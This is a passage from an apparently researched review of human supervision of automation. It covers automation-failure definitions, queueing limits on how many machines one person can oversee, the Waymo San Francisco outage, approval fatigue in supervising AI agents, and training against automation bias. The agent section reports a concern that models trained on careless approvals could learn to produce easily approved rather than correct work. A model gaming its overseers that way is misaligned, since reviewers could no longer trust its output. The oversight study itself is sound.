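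The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which supports the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues argued that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators might have been reacting to equipment that was new to them. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation brought the benefit that is supposed to come with the cost.

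The experiment is good evidence that skilled crews do not always do worse with more automation when something breaks, but much weaker evidence about what they would do the first time the procedure system itself gave a wrong instruction.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the stuck valve led to a broader one about definitions. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about human performance, and use three aviation events to challenge a narrow one. They sort the problems into groups:

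- elementary failures, such as a faulty component or a programming error that removes a function
- systemic failures, such as automation that works as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for
- breakdowns in interaction, such as a hidden mode that changes what the automation does
- human and organisational slips, such as switching a system off by accident

Endsley objected that these groups mix causes with effects. For example, someone might switch a system off by accident because its controls are confusing, which makes the slip an effect of the design. She also thought the scheme placed too much blame on operators, and she saw no evidence that people respond differently to the kinds of failure it distinguishes.

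Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had wanted to help researchers design more realistic experiments, not to trace causes or assign blame. They agreed that the effects on human performance still needed testing and said they were running experiments on systemic failures. Without those results, designers can use the scheme as a list of situations to try, but not to judge which ones are most dangerous.

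*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a classification based on skills, rules and knowledge. A skill is a practised action, a rule links a known situation to a response, and knowledge lets someone reason about a situation that no rule covers. Applied to people, the classification helps explain the limits of drills. Predictable drills mostly train skills and rules, but a surprised pilot may need knowledge to work out which rule applies.

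In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) discusses the limits of the concept of automation failure as researchers widen the boundaries of the system, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions. Several definitions make sense if researchers are asking different questions. An airline reviewing an accident may want to include training and staffing, while an experimenter needs a definition narrow enough for another laboratory to reproduce the failure. But two experiments cannot settle a dispute about the lumberjack effect if one counts a stuck valve as a failure and the other does not.

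Endsley also defended the effect with evidence from outside the laboratory. She classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and found that 58% included problems with situation awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced crews can have such problems in real aircraft, but like other accident records, they do not show whether the risk rises with more automation.

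Experiments cover only a few of the ways automation can fail. Two researchers used Skraaning and Jamieson's scheme to classify 93 failure events from studies of automated driving, and found only two studies with systemic failures. Many of the other studies used similar takeover scenarios.

Automation failures in laboratory studies also tend to occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when it will fail. Experienced pilots and operators often know which conditions cause trouble and watch more closely then. Studies with random failures may therefore underestimate how well professionals perform in familiar situations. They are a fairer test of how professionals perform in unfamiliar situations, where experience gives them no warning.

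## How many automated systems can one person supervise when several need help at once?

A driver takes back control of one car, but a remote assistant at a robotaxi company may have to help dozens, and a software developer may have several AI agents working at once. One person can supervise many machines if each needs help only occasionally, but fewer if several need help at the same time.

### The basic estimate

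Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. The classic estimate depends on how long a machine can run alone and how long each intervention takes:

number of machines = time a machine can be left alone ÷ time per intervention + 1

Suppose a drone can fly for ten minutes before it needs new instructions, and giving them takes two minutes. The operator can help five other drones in those ten minutes and then return to the first, so one person can supervise an estimated six drones (10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6).

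This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. It also leaves out the time the operator needs to catch up on what a drone has been doing. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to do this before a shift, and someone who supervises several drones has to do a small version of it with each switch.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much these omissions matter. Suppose the time between requests and the length of each intervention vary randomly around their averages, and catching up takes one extra minute:

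| Drones | Time per intervention | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 minutes (no catching up) | 2.8 minutes |
| 6 | 3 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 2.8 minutes |

With six drones, the average wait is almost three minutes even if the operator never has to catch up. One minute of catching up more than doubles that wait. It also lowers the basic estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise to 10 ÷ 3 + 1 ≈ 4.3, but even with only four drones, the wait is still nearly three minutes.

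A wait of three minutes may not matter if the drone can circle safely. It matters a lot if the drone is low on fuel. When all the drones ask for help at the same moment, the limit depends on how long they can wait:

number of machines = time a machine can safely wait ÷ time per intervention + 1

If a drone can safely wait five minutes and each intervention takes three, the number of drones one operator can handle when all need help at once is 5 ÷ 3 + 1 ≈ 2.7. The operator can save only two, because they would reach the third after six minutes, a minute too late.

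### One cause, many requests

Companies with large fleets usually have a pool of assistants. Suppose 100 driverless vehicles send 50 requests for help an hour, and three assistants can each handle 30 an hour:

share of time busy = 50 ÷ (3 × 30) ≈ 56%

If the requests are independent, about 30% of them have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is 27 seconds. If each assistant answered only a third of the fleet instead of sharing all the requests, the average wait would be two and a half minutes, because vehicles would sometimes queue for one assistant while another was idle. But an assistant who shares the whole fleet usually knows nothing about a vehicle before the request arrives, so sharing works best when people can understand each question quickly.

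Now suppose a power cut darkens the traffic lights and the fleet sends requests at four times the usual rate, or 200 an hour. The assistants can answer 90 an hour, so the backlog grows by 110 an hour. After an hour, more requests would be waiting than there are vehicles in the fleet.

That can't happen if a waiting vehicle sends no new requests. In the power cut, each moving vehicle sends two requests an hour. The number of stopped vehicles reaches about 35 after half an hour and 48 after an hour, then levels off at 55, because the other 45 send 90 requests an hour, which is all the assistants can answer. By then, a vehicle that sends a request stays stopped for about 37 minutes. After the lights come back on, the assistants need about an hour to clear the backlog.

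A three-hour power cut would barely show in the company's monthly figures. During the cut, the fleet sends about 325 requests instead of the usual 150. Over a 30-day month, that raises the average from 50 requests an hour to 50.2, and the share of time the assistants are busy from 55.6% to 55.8%. To keep up with 200 requests an hour, the company would need seven assistants, who would be busy only 24% of the time on an ordinary day. Woods and Patterson's escalation principle, that a spreading fault creates more work, therefore applies to a fleet as well as to a single plant.

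### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant supplies information or suggests a path, but the car's software does the driving.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out, requests spiked and a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

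In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo reported that its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times in the affected area during the peak of the outage. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

Waymo's figure is the number of stops, so a car that stopped three times adds three to the total. SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently treating each stop as a separate car.

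More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest would be about 64 stops, close to the number of cars that people had to retrieve. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved a car by hand twice. SFCTA puts the total at 63 or more.

Each stop lasted at least two minutes, so the cars were stopped for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly much longer. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic.

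At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, according to SFCTA. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation itself. City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, the head of the city's emergency department said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was in effect a second queue, filled by the same power cut as the first. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

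### Was it a shortage of people?

The evidence mostly fits Waymo's explanation that the cars were waiting for answers. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so the cars could generally cross them, and nearly all of the stopped cars drove on without anyone fetching them. But waits like this can result from too many questions as well as too few people to answer them, and several other things went wrong that evening.

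Waymo's own rule about asking permission at dark traffic signals created much of the demand for help. A car that can already handle a dark signal gains little from asking, and the rule was harmless only while few cars asked at once. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross with less hesitation. Informing the whole fleet in advance can save more work than adding assistants to answer the same question repeatedly.

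Some cars may also have been unable to reach an assistant, however many were on duty. The outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo did not mention network failures in its account, so it is unclear how many of the stops they caused.

Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear a jam like that, somebody has to work out which car should move first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately. An assistant could give one car a good answer and leave it stuck behind another that was still waiting for help.

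Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". If the company in the invented example kept no more than 45 of its 100 vehicles on the road after the power failed, they would send at most 90 requests an hour, which three assistants could just handle. Managers have to act early because a car stuck in traffic can't easily return to its depot.

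Waymo has not published the figures needed to work out how much each cause contributed: how many requests arrived each minute, how many assistants were on duty and how long each car waited. At the March hearing, its director of product management said the company analyses demand in detail and can increase assistance when needed. That may be true of ordinary surges, but the extra assistance did not arrive in time on 20 December.

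Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could combine all of these problems on a larger scale, and damaged roads would give the cars better reason to request help. A general update about power cuts would not resolve those requests.

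### How many cars per assistant?

Waymo (2026) says that, as of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. KQED says that Waymo "employs" 70 assistants, but that number includes only those on duty at one time, so the full staff must be larger.

There are 43 cars per assistant, but the assistants don't watch them. When a car sends a question, an available assistant answers it, usually within seconds, and then becomes available again. Some of the 3,000 cars will be charging or under repair, which lowers the real ratio. But the 70 include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police, so fewer than 70 people may be free to answer ordinary questions.

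The ratio also means little unless we know how often each car requests help. If an answer takes 30 seconds, the basic estimate allows one assistant to support 43 cars if each goes at least 21 minutes between requests. The assistant would be overwhelmed if each car needed help every ten minutes, and would have almost nothing to do if each needed it once a day. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator asked refused to say how often their assistants step in.

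Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a good plan for one truck, but hundreds of vehicles pulling over at once could create a hazard of their own, especially in a city with few places to stop.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in a letter published with Interiano's that it tracks how busy its assistants are and reduces the number of available robotaxis when necessary. It can also call in more assistants or transfer work to another centre. Unlike a fixed ratio, this approach adjusts the number of active cars to the help available at that moment. It works only if the company can take cars off the road faster than requests build up.

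Better software can cut the number of requests but may leave the harder ones. Motional told the senator that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. If the remaining requests take longer to understand, each assistant can handle fewer per hour, and a company that cuts staff in proportion to the drop in requests could have longer waits.

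Markey's office emphasizes latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Long signal delays would be dangerous if assistants steered the cars, but they played little part in San Francisco, where the queue for assistants mattered far more. A two-minute stop is 480 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay.

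A quick answer can also be wrong. The same report describes a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. This case reversed the usual pattern of automation bias, because the car followed a person's mistake. The report does not say whether the assistant was busy, so the case is evidence that remote help can fail, but not that overload causes the failure.

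### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and checks the result. A developer might ask one agent to fix a bug while others write tests or update a database. The agents may pause for approval before risky steps, so the developer faces a queue of requests much like the one robotaxi assistants face.

The basic estimate needs a change here. A question about a traffic signal takes about as long to answer whether the car has been driving for ten minutes or an hour. An agent that works alone for an hour may produce far more for the developer to review. Suppose a review takes 30 seconds plus one-fifth of the time the agent has been working:

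- agent works for 10 minutes: 10 ÷ 2.5 + 1 = 5 agents
- agent works for 60 minutes: 60 ÷ 12.5 + 1 = 5.8 agents

In this example, the developer can supervise at most six agents, however long the agents can work without help. To supervise more, the developer has to review a smaller share of the work or review it faster. A developer who approves each ten-minute piece of work after a five-second glance could in theory keep up with 121 agents, but would barely be supervising them.

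Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are becoming less able to supervise AI agents. A supervisor has to pursue their own goal, follow what the agent is doing and judge whether each step is safe, while the agent generates plans, tool commands and results faster than anyone can read them. After approving many requests in a row, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They add that long use of AI erodes the skills supervisors need, much as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

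This position paper contains no measurements of its own. Its account of approval fatigue is based on other people's research and users' reports of their experience. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they don't show how quickly attention falls, or whether someone supervising five agents misses more than someone supervising one.

The most specific evidence in the paper comes from research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These habits save time and are sensible as long as plans and tests are usually good. They fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, because the developer then has no other check. This is direct evidence of how people review agents' work, but it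 does not establish that workload causes the shortcuts, since a developer with only one agent and plenty of time might take them too.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of the models' output, so if careless approvals become training data, later models could learn to produce work that gets approved easily, whether or not it is right. The argument is plausible, but how strong it is depends on how much companies rely on such approvals and how well they filter them.

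Two reports from August 2026 reach similar conclusions by analysis. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists ways groups of agents could fail, including oversight becoming saturated faster than people can intervene. It focuses mainly on interactions between agents. If one agent passes a mistake to several others, one problem can become many before anyone sees the first request for help, so the requests a person receives may share a cause, like those in San Francisco.

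The other report, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), reviews 240 documented testing practices and argues that agents give their operators more to supervise and less time to intervene. In the basic estimate, an agent that delegates work to other agents can safely be left alone for less time and needs longer interventions, and both changes reduce the number one person can supervise. The report leaves open whether people can supervise such systems, partly because finding out would require experiments with human operators, which the 240 practices do not cover.

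Richard and colleagues give a second reason, which makes such experiments harder to design. People can decide how far to rely on a system only if its performance is reasonably stable. An agent that keeps a memory of past work may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. An operator's estimate of how often it makes mistakes could then be out of date, and so could the result of an experiment on how many such agents one person can supervise.

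Approval rates alone would be a poor measure in these experiments. If 98 out of 100 requests deserve approval, a careful reviewer approves 98 and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100, a difference too small to notice in ordinary use. Counting interruptions helps a little, since a person may let an agent run and step in only when something looks wrong. But few interruptions could mean either that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching.

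A clearer test would be to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones, vary the number of agents each person supervises, and count how many people stop. Some of the harmful requests should reach all the agents at once. The same design would suit security centres, where analysts review alerts from intrusion-detection software and one attack can set off many alerts. An analyst who recognises the common cause can deal with those alerts together, but one who opens them in order may still be on the first few when the attack spreads.

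## Which kinds of training help?

Training could address several weaknesses that lead to coordination breakdowns. People who rarely check automation might check it more after seeing it fail. Pilots who know an emergency only in its standard form could practise other forms of it. Operators could do some of the machine's work by hand so that they can still do it when the machine stops. All of this takes time and often a simulator, so a simple warning would be more convenient if it worked equally well.

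### Is a warning enough?

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of the students had an automated aid that named its cause. These students could check the diagnosis by opening a few readings, such as tank levels and gas flows. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

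The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not hard to identify.

Most of the students took the warning seriously. On average, they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had still opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it did not.

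Every student with an aid got the warning, so the experiment cannot show how many more would have followed the wrong diagnosis without it. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared different instructions for participants selecting job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The information about errors made people check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

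It is less clear that the information about errors improved decisions. People who received it rated their own decisions more highly, which is weak evidence. People who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants, but careful people may check more and choose better with or without this information.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also finds that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Training that reduced the bias without preventing it could still be worthwhile, though.

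### Seeing the aid fail

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested whether experiencing a failure does more than hearing that one is possible. They trained 88 engineering students on the same simulation and gave all of them the warning. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis:

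| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, students who had already seen the aid fail were about a quarter as likely to follow the next wrong diagnosis. But only 11 students made this mistake, so the evidence is not strong. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test the researchers used, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

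The benefit also came almost entirely from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by only one student. The effect of the early failure may have worn off by then, or the difference between short and long sessions may be due to chance.

An early failure had a more lasting effect on how much students checked. In the two groups that worked through the longer sessions, Manzey and colleagues found that students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly over two hours. However, the early failure had hardly any visible effect on whether these students caught the final error.

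More checking can help only people who would otherwise have checked too little. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower.

Students who had seen the early failure did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking even as their trust returned. A company that used trust surveys to decide when to repeat the training might therefore repeat it too soon.

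### A different kind of failure

An aid that both raises alarms and diagnoses faults can also fail by raising no alarm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experience with these silent failures also makes people more careful about wrong diagnoses. They trained 24 engineering students on a version of the same simulation and excluded one from the analysis for not following instructions. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults they met in training. The rest saw it work perfectly but were told it might fail.

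The students then worked for 100 minutes. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of those who had only heard about failures did not notice it before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. The latter group had also been opening more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute versus 14.

The second time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The untrained students had learned about as much from one missed alarm as the others had from the training. The training is still valuable, because the first missed alarm in a real plant may cause an accident.

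Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers across the two groups. Experiencing missed alarms had not made students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings during the session.

Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found the reverse. Students who encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to learn that one function of a machine is unreliable without becoming more suspicious of the others. This is often reasonable, since a machine with a reliable alarm can still give poor diagnoses. But it means trainers have to demonstrate a failure of each main function, which requires many demonstrations for a complex machine.

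Trainers also have to make sure people notice the failures. Bahner and colleagues asked students to record every fault during training and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Participants in the 1993 complacency experiment got no such feedback, which may be why many kept overlooking malfunctions. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and nobody has compared the same training with and without feedback.

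### Teaching people how to check

Many of those who followed wrong diagnoses had already opened the right readings, so teaching people how to use those readings might help. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students left out more of the check when it took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the steps when they needed only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to try out controls to tell two faults apart. Students whose aid carried out repairs by itself were the most likely to skip trying out the controls.

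Trainers could concentrate on these difficult checks and explain which faults people would miss by skipping them. They could also ask people to predict a reading before opening it, so that a wrong value would stand out. Both ideas fit the students' errors, but neither experiment tested them.

Some of the students' habits did not need correcting. As they gained experience, they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening most of the essential ones. Telling them to check everything would have added work without making the aid's errors much easier to catch.

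### Unpredictable practice for pilots

Dutch researchers tested a different kind of training on 20 airline pilots in two groups of ten. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which most of them did not know well. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs with the same three problems: engine failure during take-off, engine failure on a low pass over the runway, and rudder failure on a low pass. Both groups spent about half an hour flying.

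The predictable group knew what would fail and practised each problem several times in a row. The unpredictable group flew the problems in mixed order, with different winds and timings, and at first knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers explained each problem after the first of every two runs, so these pilots also learned the correct response.

The main test combined familiar faults in a new way. As the pilots took off from another airport, one engine lost most of its power. Later, the rudder lost most of its effect. They then had to land, which they had not practised with these faults. At low speed, the remaining controls could not hold the aircraft steady against strong thrust on one side, so the pilots had to land fast or use very little thrust.

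Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two in the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the working engine was at an average of 19% of full throttle in the unpredictable group and 56% in the predictable group.

Casner's co-author Geven had argued that standard drills leave pilots without practice at recognising an emergency. In the Dutch study, the unpredictable group was not significantly faster at identifying either fault, but rated the events as easier to understand and handled the aircraft better. Varied practice seems to have taught these pilots more about how thrust, speed and the controls affect one another, which they could apply to a landing nobody had taught them.

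The benefit did not clearly extend to an unrelated fault. In another test, where the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, the unpredictable group took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the predictable group 136 seconds. Only nine pilots in each group gave a usable time, so the unpredictable group's true average could be anywhere from about 15 seconds slower to 50 seconds faster than the predictable group's. The groups also did not differ significantly in how surprised or startled they felt.

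The researchers included the airspeed test mainly to check that the two groups were comparable, so it was not designed to detect a small general benefit. Still, its result fits those for missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. In both cases, training helped with the problems it covered, but there is no good evidence that it made people better at handling problems in general.

The group given unpredictable training had taken longer to identify faults during practice. An airline that judged the two courses by pilots' performance during training might therefore have chosen the less useful one. Standard checks encourage this mistake because they reward good performance in rehearsed situations.

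The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers moved a few pilots between groups to balance their experience, so the assignment was not fully random. Three pilots in the unpredictable group ran out of roll control during practice, which may have taught them something extra, though the difference in landings remained significant without them. Pilots who already know their aircraft well might gain less. The practice was both unpredictable and varied, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

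### Managing startle

Training for startle and surprise was about to become mandatory for airline pilots at the time of that experiment. Varied practice may help with surprise, but it does less for the physical shock of startle. In *Startle Effect Management*, Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) set out to develop a technique for pilots to reduce the effects of startle, and a training session to teach it.

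Such a technique has to save more time than it takes. In the earlier example, identifying a stall and recovering from it gave a time-pressure ratio of (10 + 12) ÷ 20 = 1.1. If the pilot spends four seconds calming down and then identifies the stall in three, the ratio falls to (4 + 3 + 12) ÷ 20 = 0.95. If identifying the stall still takes 10 seconds, the ratio rises to 1.3. A good trial would therefore measure how soon pilots take the right action, as well as how calm they feel.

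Practice can also teach the wrong habit. To rehearse recovering from a stall, pilots may fly the simulator into one themselves, ignoring warnings they should respond to on a real flight. Some training experts think pilots should practise only situations in which they respond immediately.

### Which skills fade?

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues was a small test of Bainbridge's claim that both physical skill and knowledge fade without use. Students ran the life-support system by hand for 40 minutes, worked with one of three aids for two hours, and then ran it by hand again. One aid carried out the repair steps itself once the student approved them, while students using the other two did the steps themselves.

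By the end, the students who had kept carrying out the steps had improved at keeping the oxygen within its target range, while those whose aid had done the steps for them had become slightly worse. But all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster.

A likely reason is that checking the aid's diagnoses kept the students in practice at diagnosing faults, while the third group had no similar practice at controlling the oxygen. If so, whether a person still uses a skill matters more than whether it is physical or mental. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley and Kiris that fits this explanation. People who had used an automated adviser for a planning task took longer to make decisions when they had to work without it.

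The evidence for a loss of control skill is weak. The researchers found the loss only when they combined the two groups that carried out the steps themselves and compared them with the third. The students were also beginners, so the third group's result may reflect a missed chance to improve more than the loss of an existing skill. An experienced pilot would probably lose little skill in two hours, but airline pilots work with automation for years, and the experiment may understate the loss over that time.

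This suggests that pilots should practise all the work the automation normally does, including the planning. A pilot who turns off the autopilot and still follows a route on the flight computer's map practises steering, but gets much less practice at working out where the aircraft is and what it should do next.

### What training cannot do

All of these experiments tested people on the same day as the training. The longest follow-up after a failure of the aid was about two hours. Pilots and plant operators need the benefit to last for months, during which the automation may never fail. Researchers could measure how quickly the benefit fades by giving several groups the same training and testing each group once, after a day, a month or six months. Testing the same people repeatedly would not work as well, because each test would also train them.

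Even training with lasting effects can only reduce the time a task requires; it cannot increase the time available. If training cuts the time a pilot needs to identify a stall from 10 seconds to 5, the ratio in the earlier example falls from 1.1 to (5 + 12) ÷ 20 = 0.85. But if the aircraft is lower and the pilot has only 10 seconds, the ratio is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 even if the pilot recognises the stall at once.

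Surprises are also hard to rehearse, because a failure fully surprises people only once. Among the students who had only heard that the aid could miss a fault, the share who overlooked one fell from 80% to 22% after a single example. An instructor who used the same failure again would be testing whether they remembered it. Airlines can keep inventing new scenarios and combining familiar faults in new ways, an approach that helped the Dutch pilots. But they cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, and the tests so far give little reason to expect that practice with other faults will prepare people for it.

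## Who or what should monitor, and when should the task change hands?

Training prepares people for an existing job, but designers can also change the job by deciding how much of it the machine does, whether that share stays the same all day, and who else checks the result.

### Should the machine stop before it chooses?

With a fixed division of work, the machine always does the same parts of the task. The 2014 meta-analysis of degrees of automation suggested that people cope much worse with a failure once the machine has been choosing actions as well as analysing information. If so, designers should let the machine gather and analyse information but leave the choice of action to a person.

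That would give up some of the benefit of automation on ordinary days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person with good displays makes 3 mistakes in 100 routine decisions and a machine makes 2. The machine breaks down once in 1,000 decisions. The person then handles the breakdown badly 10% of the time if they have been making the choices, and 30% of the time if the machine has. For every 1,000 decisions, letting the machine choose means:

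- 10 fewer routine mistakes (30 − 20)
- 0.2 more badly handled breakdowns (0.3 − 0.1)

Keeping the choice with the person is therefore better only if a badly handled breakdown is more than 50 times as harmful as a routine mistake. That could easily be true for an aircraft close to the ground, but it is probably false for a machine that sorts parcels.

People also have too little time to make some decisions themselves. A collision-avoidance system tells pilots to climb because they may have only seconds to work out which way to go. A display that only showed the other aircraft might keep them better informed but make them react too late to avoid it.

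### Giving the gauges back

In adaptive automation, tasks move between person and machine over time. In the 1993 complacency experiment, people caught few of the malfunctions that the software missed. *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether people would supervise the software better after monitoring the gauges themselves for ten minutes.

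Participants did the same kind of flight simulation in three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Another group did so only if they had been missing too many malfunctions. A control group left the gauges to the software throughout.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report, gives figures from what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the malfunctions that the software missed. After the manual period, the two groups that could take the gauges back caught about 62%. The control group caught about 30% in the ten minutes after that period.

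The two rules for returning the gauges worked about equally well, perhaps because nearly the same people regained control under both. The cut-off for the second group was a detection rate of 57%, and since the average was 35%, most people probably fell below it. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, although they had caught more malfunctions to begin with.

The benefit faded over the following blocks. Another group took the gauges back twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions, and did better overall after the first return than before it. On that schedule, people work by hand for ten minutes in every 30, so they do a third of the work that the software was supposed to do.

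It is not clear why the manual period helped. People may have got back into the habit of looking at the gauges, or they may have learned how often the gauges went wrong. The change of routine may also have reminded them to check. Testing a group that got a spoken reminder while the software kept running would show whether the manual work was necessary.

### Watching the machine or watching something else

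In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) found that people monitored better when the machine did more, which at first seems to be the opposite result. Participants controlled a simulated process and watched for events in a second task. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran the main task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants ran it by hand for the rest. A dissertation that seems to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports 30 participants.

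The longer the automation ran the main task, the better people did on a second, separate task. In the 1996 experiment, however, people had to monitor the task that the software was doing. The two results are consistent if automation frees attention and people use it for something other than checking the automation.

Performance on the main task depended more on how much the automation did than on how long it ran. People performed best at the low level, which the dissertation calls "batch processing", where the person chooses the actions and the computer carries them out. This gives some support to leaving choices with people. Intermediate levels improved situation awareness, but people did not perform better or report less work.

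The level and the length of time that worked best separately did not work best together. A designer who picks each from a separate experiment may therefore get a worse system than either result would suggest.

### The cost of switching

Morrison's report also describes an experiment in which people could hand a tracking task to reliable software for two minutes at a time. They did this three to ten times in each 20-minute session. In other sessions, the computer made the switches, copying another participant's pattern and warning people just before each one. Early results suggested that performance fell as the number of switches rose, but fell less when people controlled the switches themselves.

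People who were already struggling may have asked for help more often, which would make switching look more harmful than it was. That explanation does not apply to the sessions in which the computer copied someone else's pattern, but the report does not give separate results for those sessions.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, switched a tracking task between pilot and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. In a closely related study, *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*, pilots tracked less accurately as the cycles got longer, but performance on their other two tasks did not seem to decline. Frequent switches may harm performance less when they come at regular intervals and the pilot can anticipate the next one. None of these experiments gives an interval that a designer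 could safely use in a different system.

### Relief at the wrong moment

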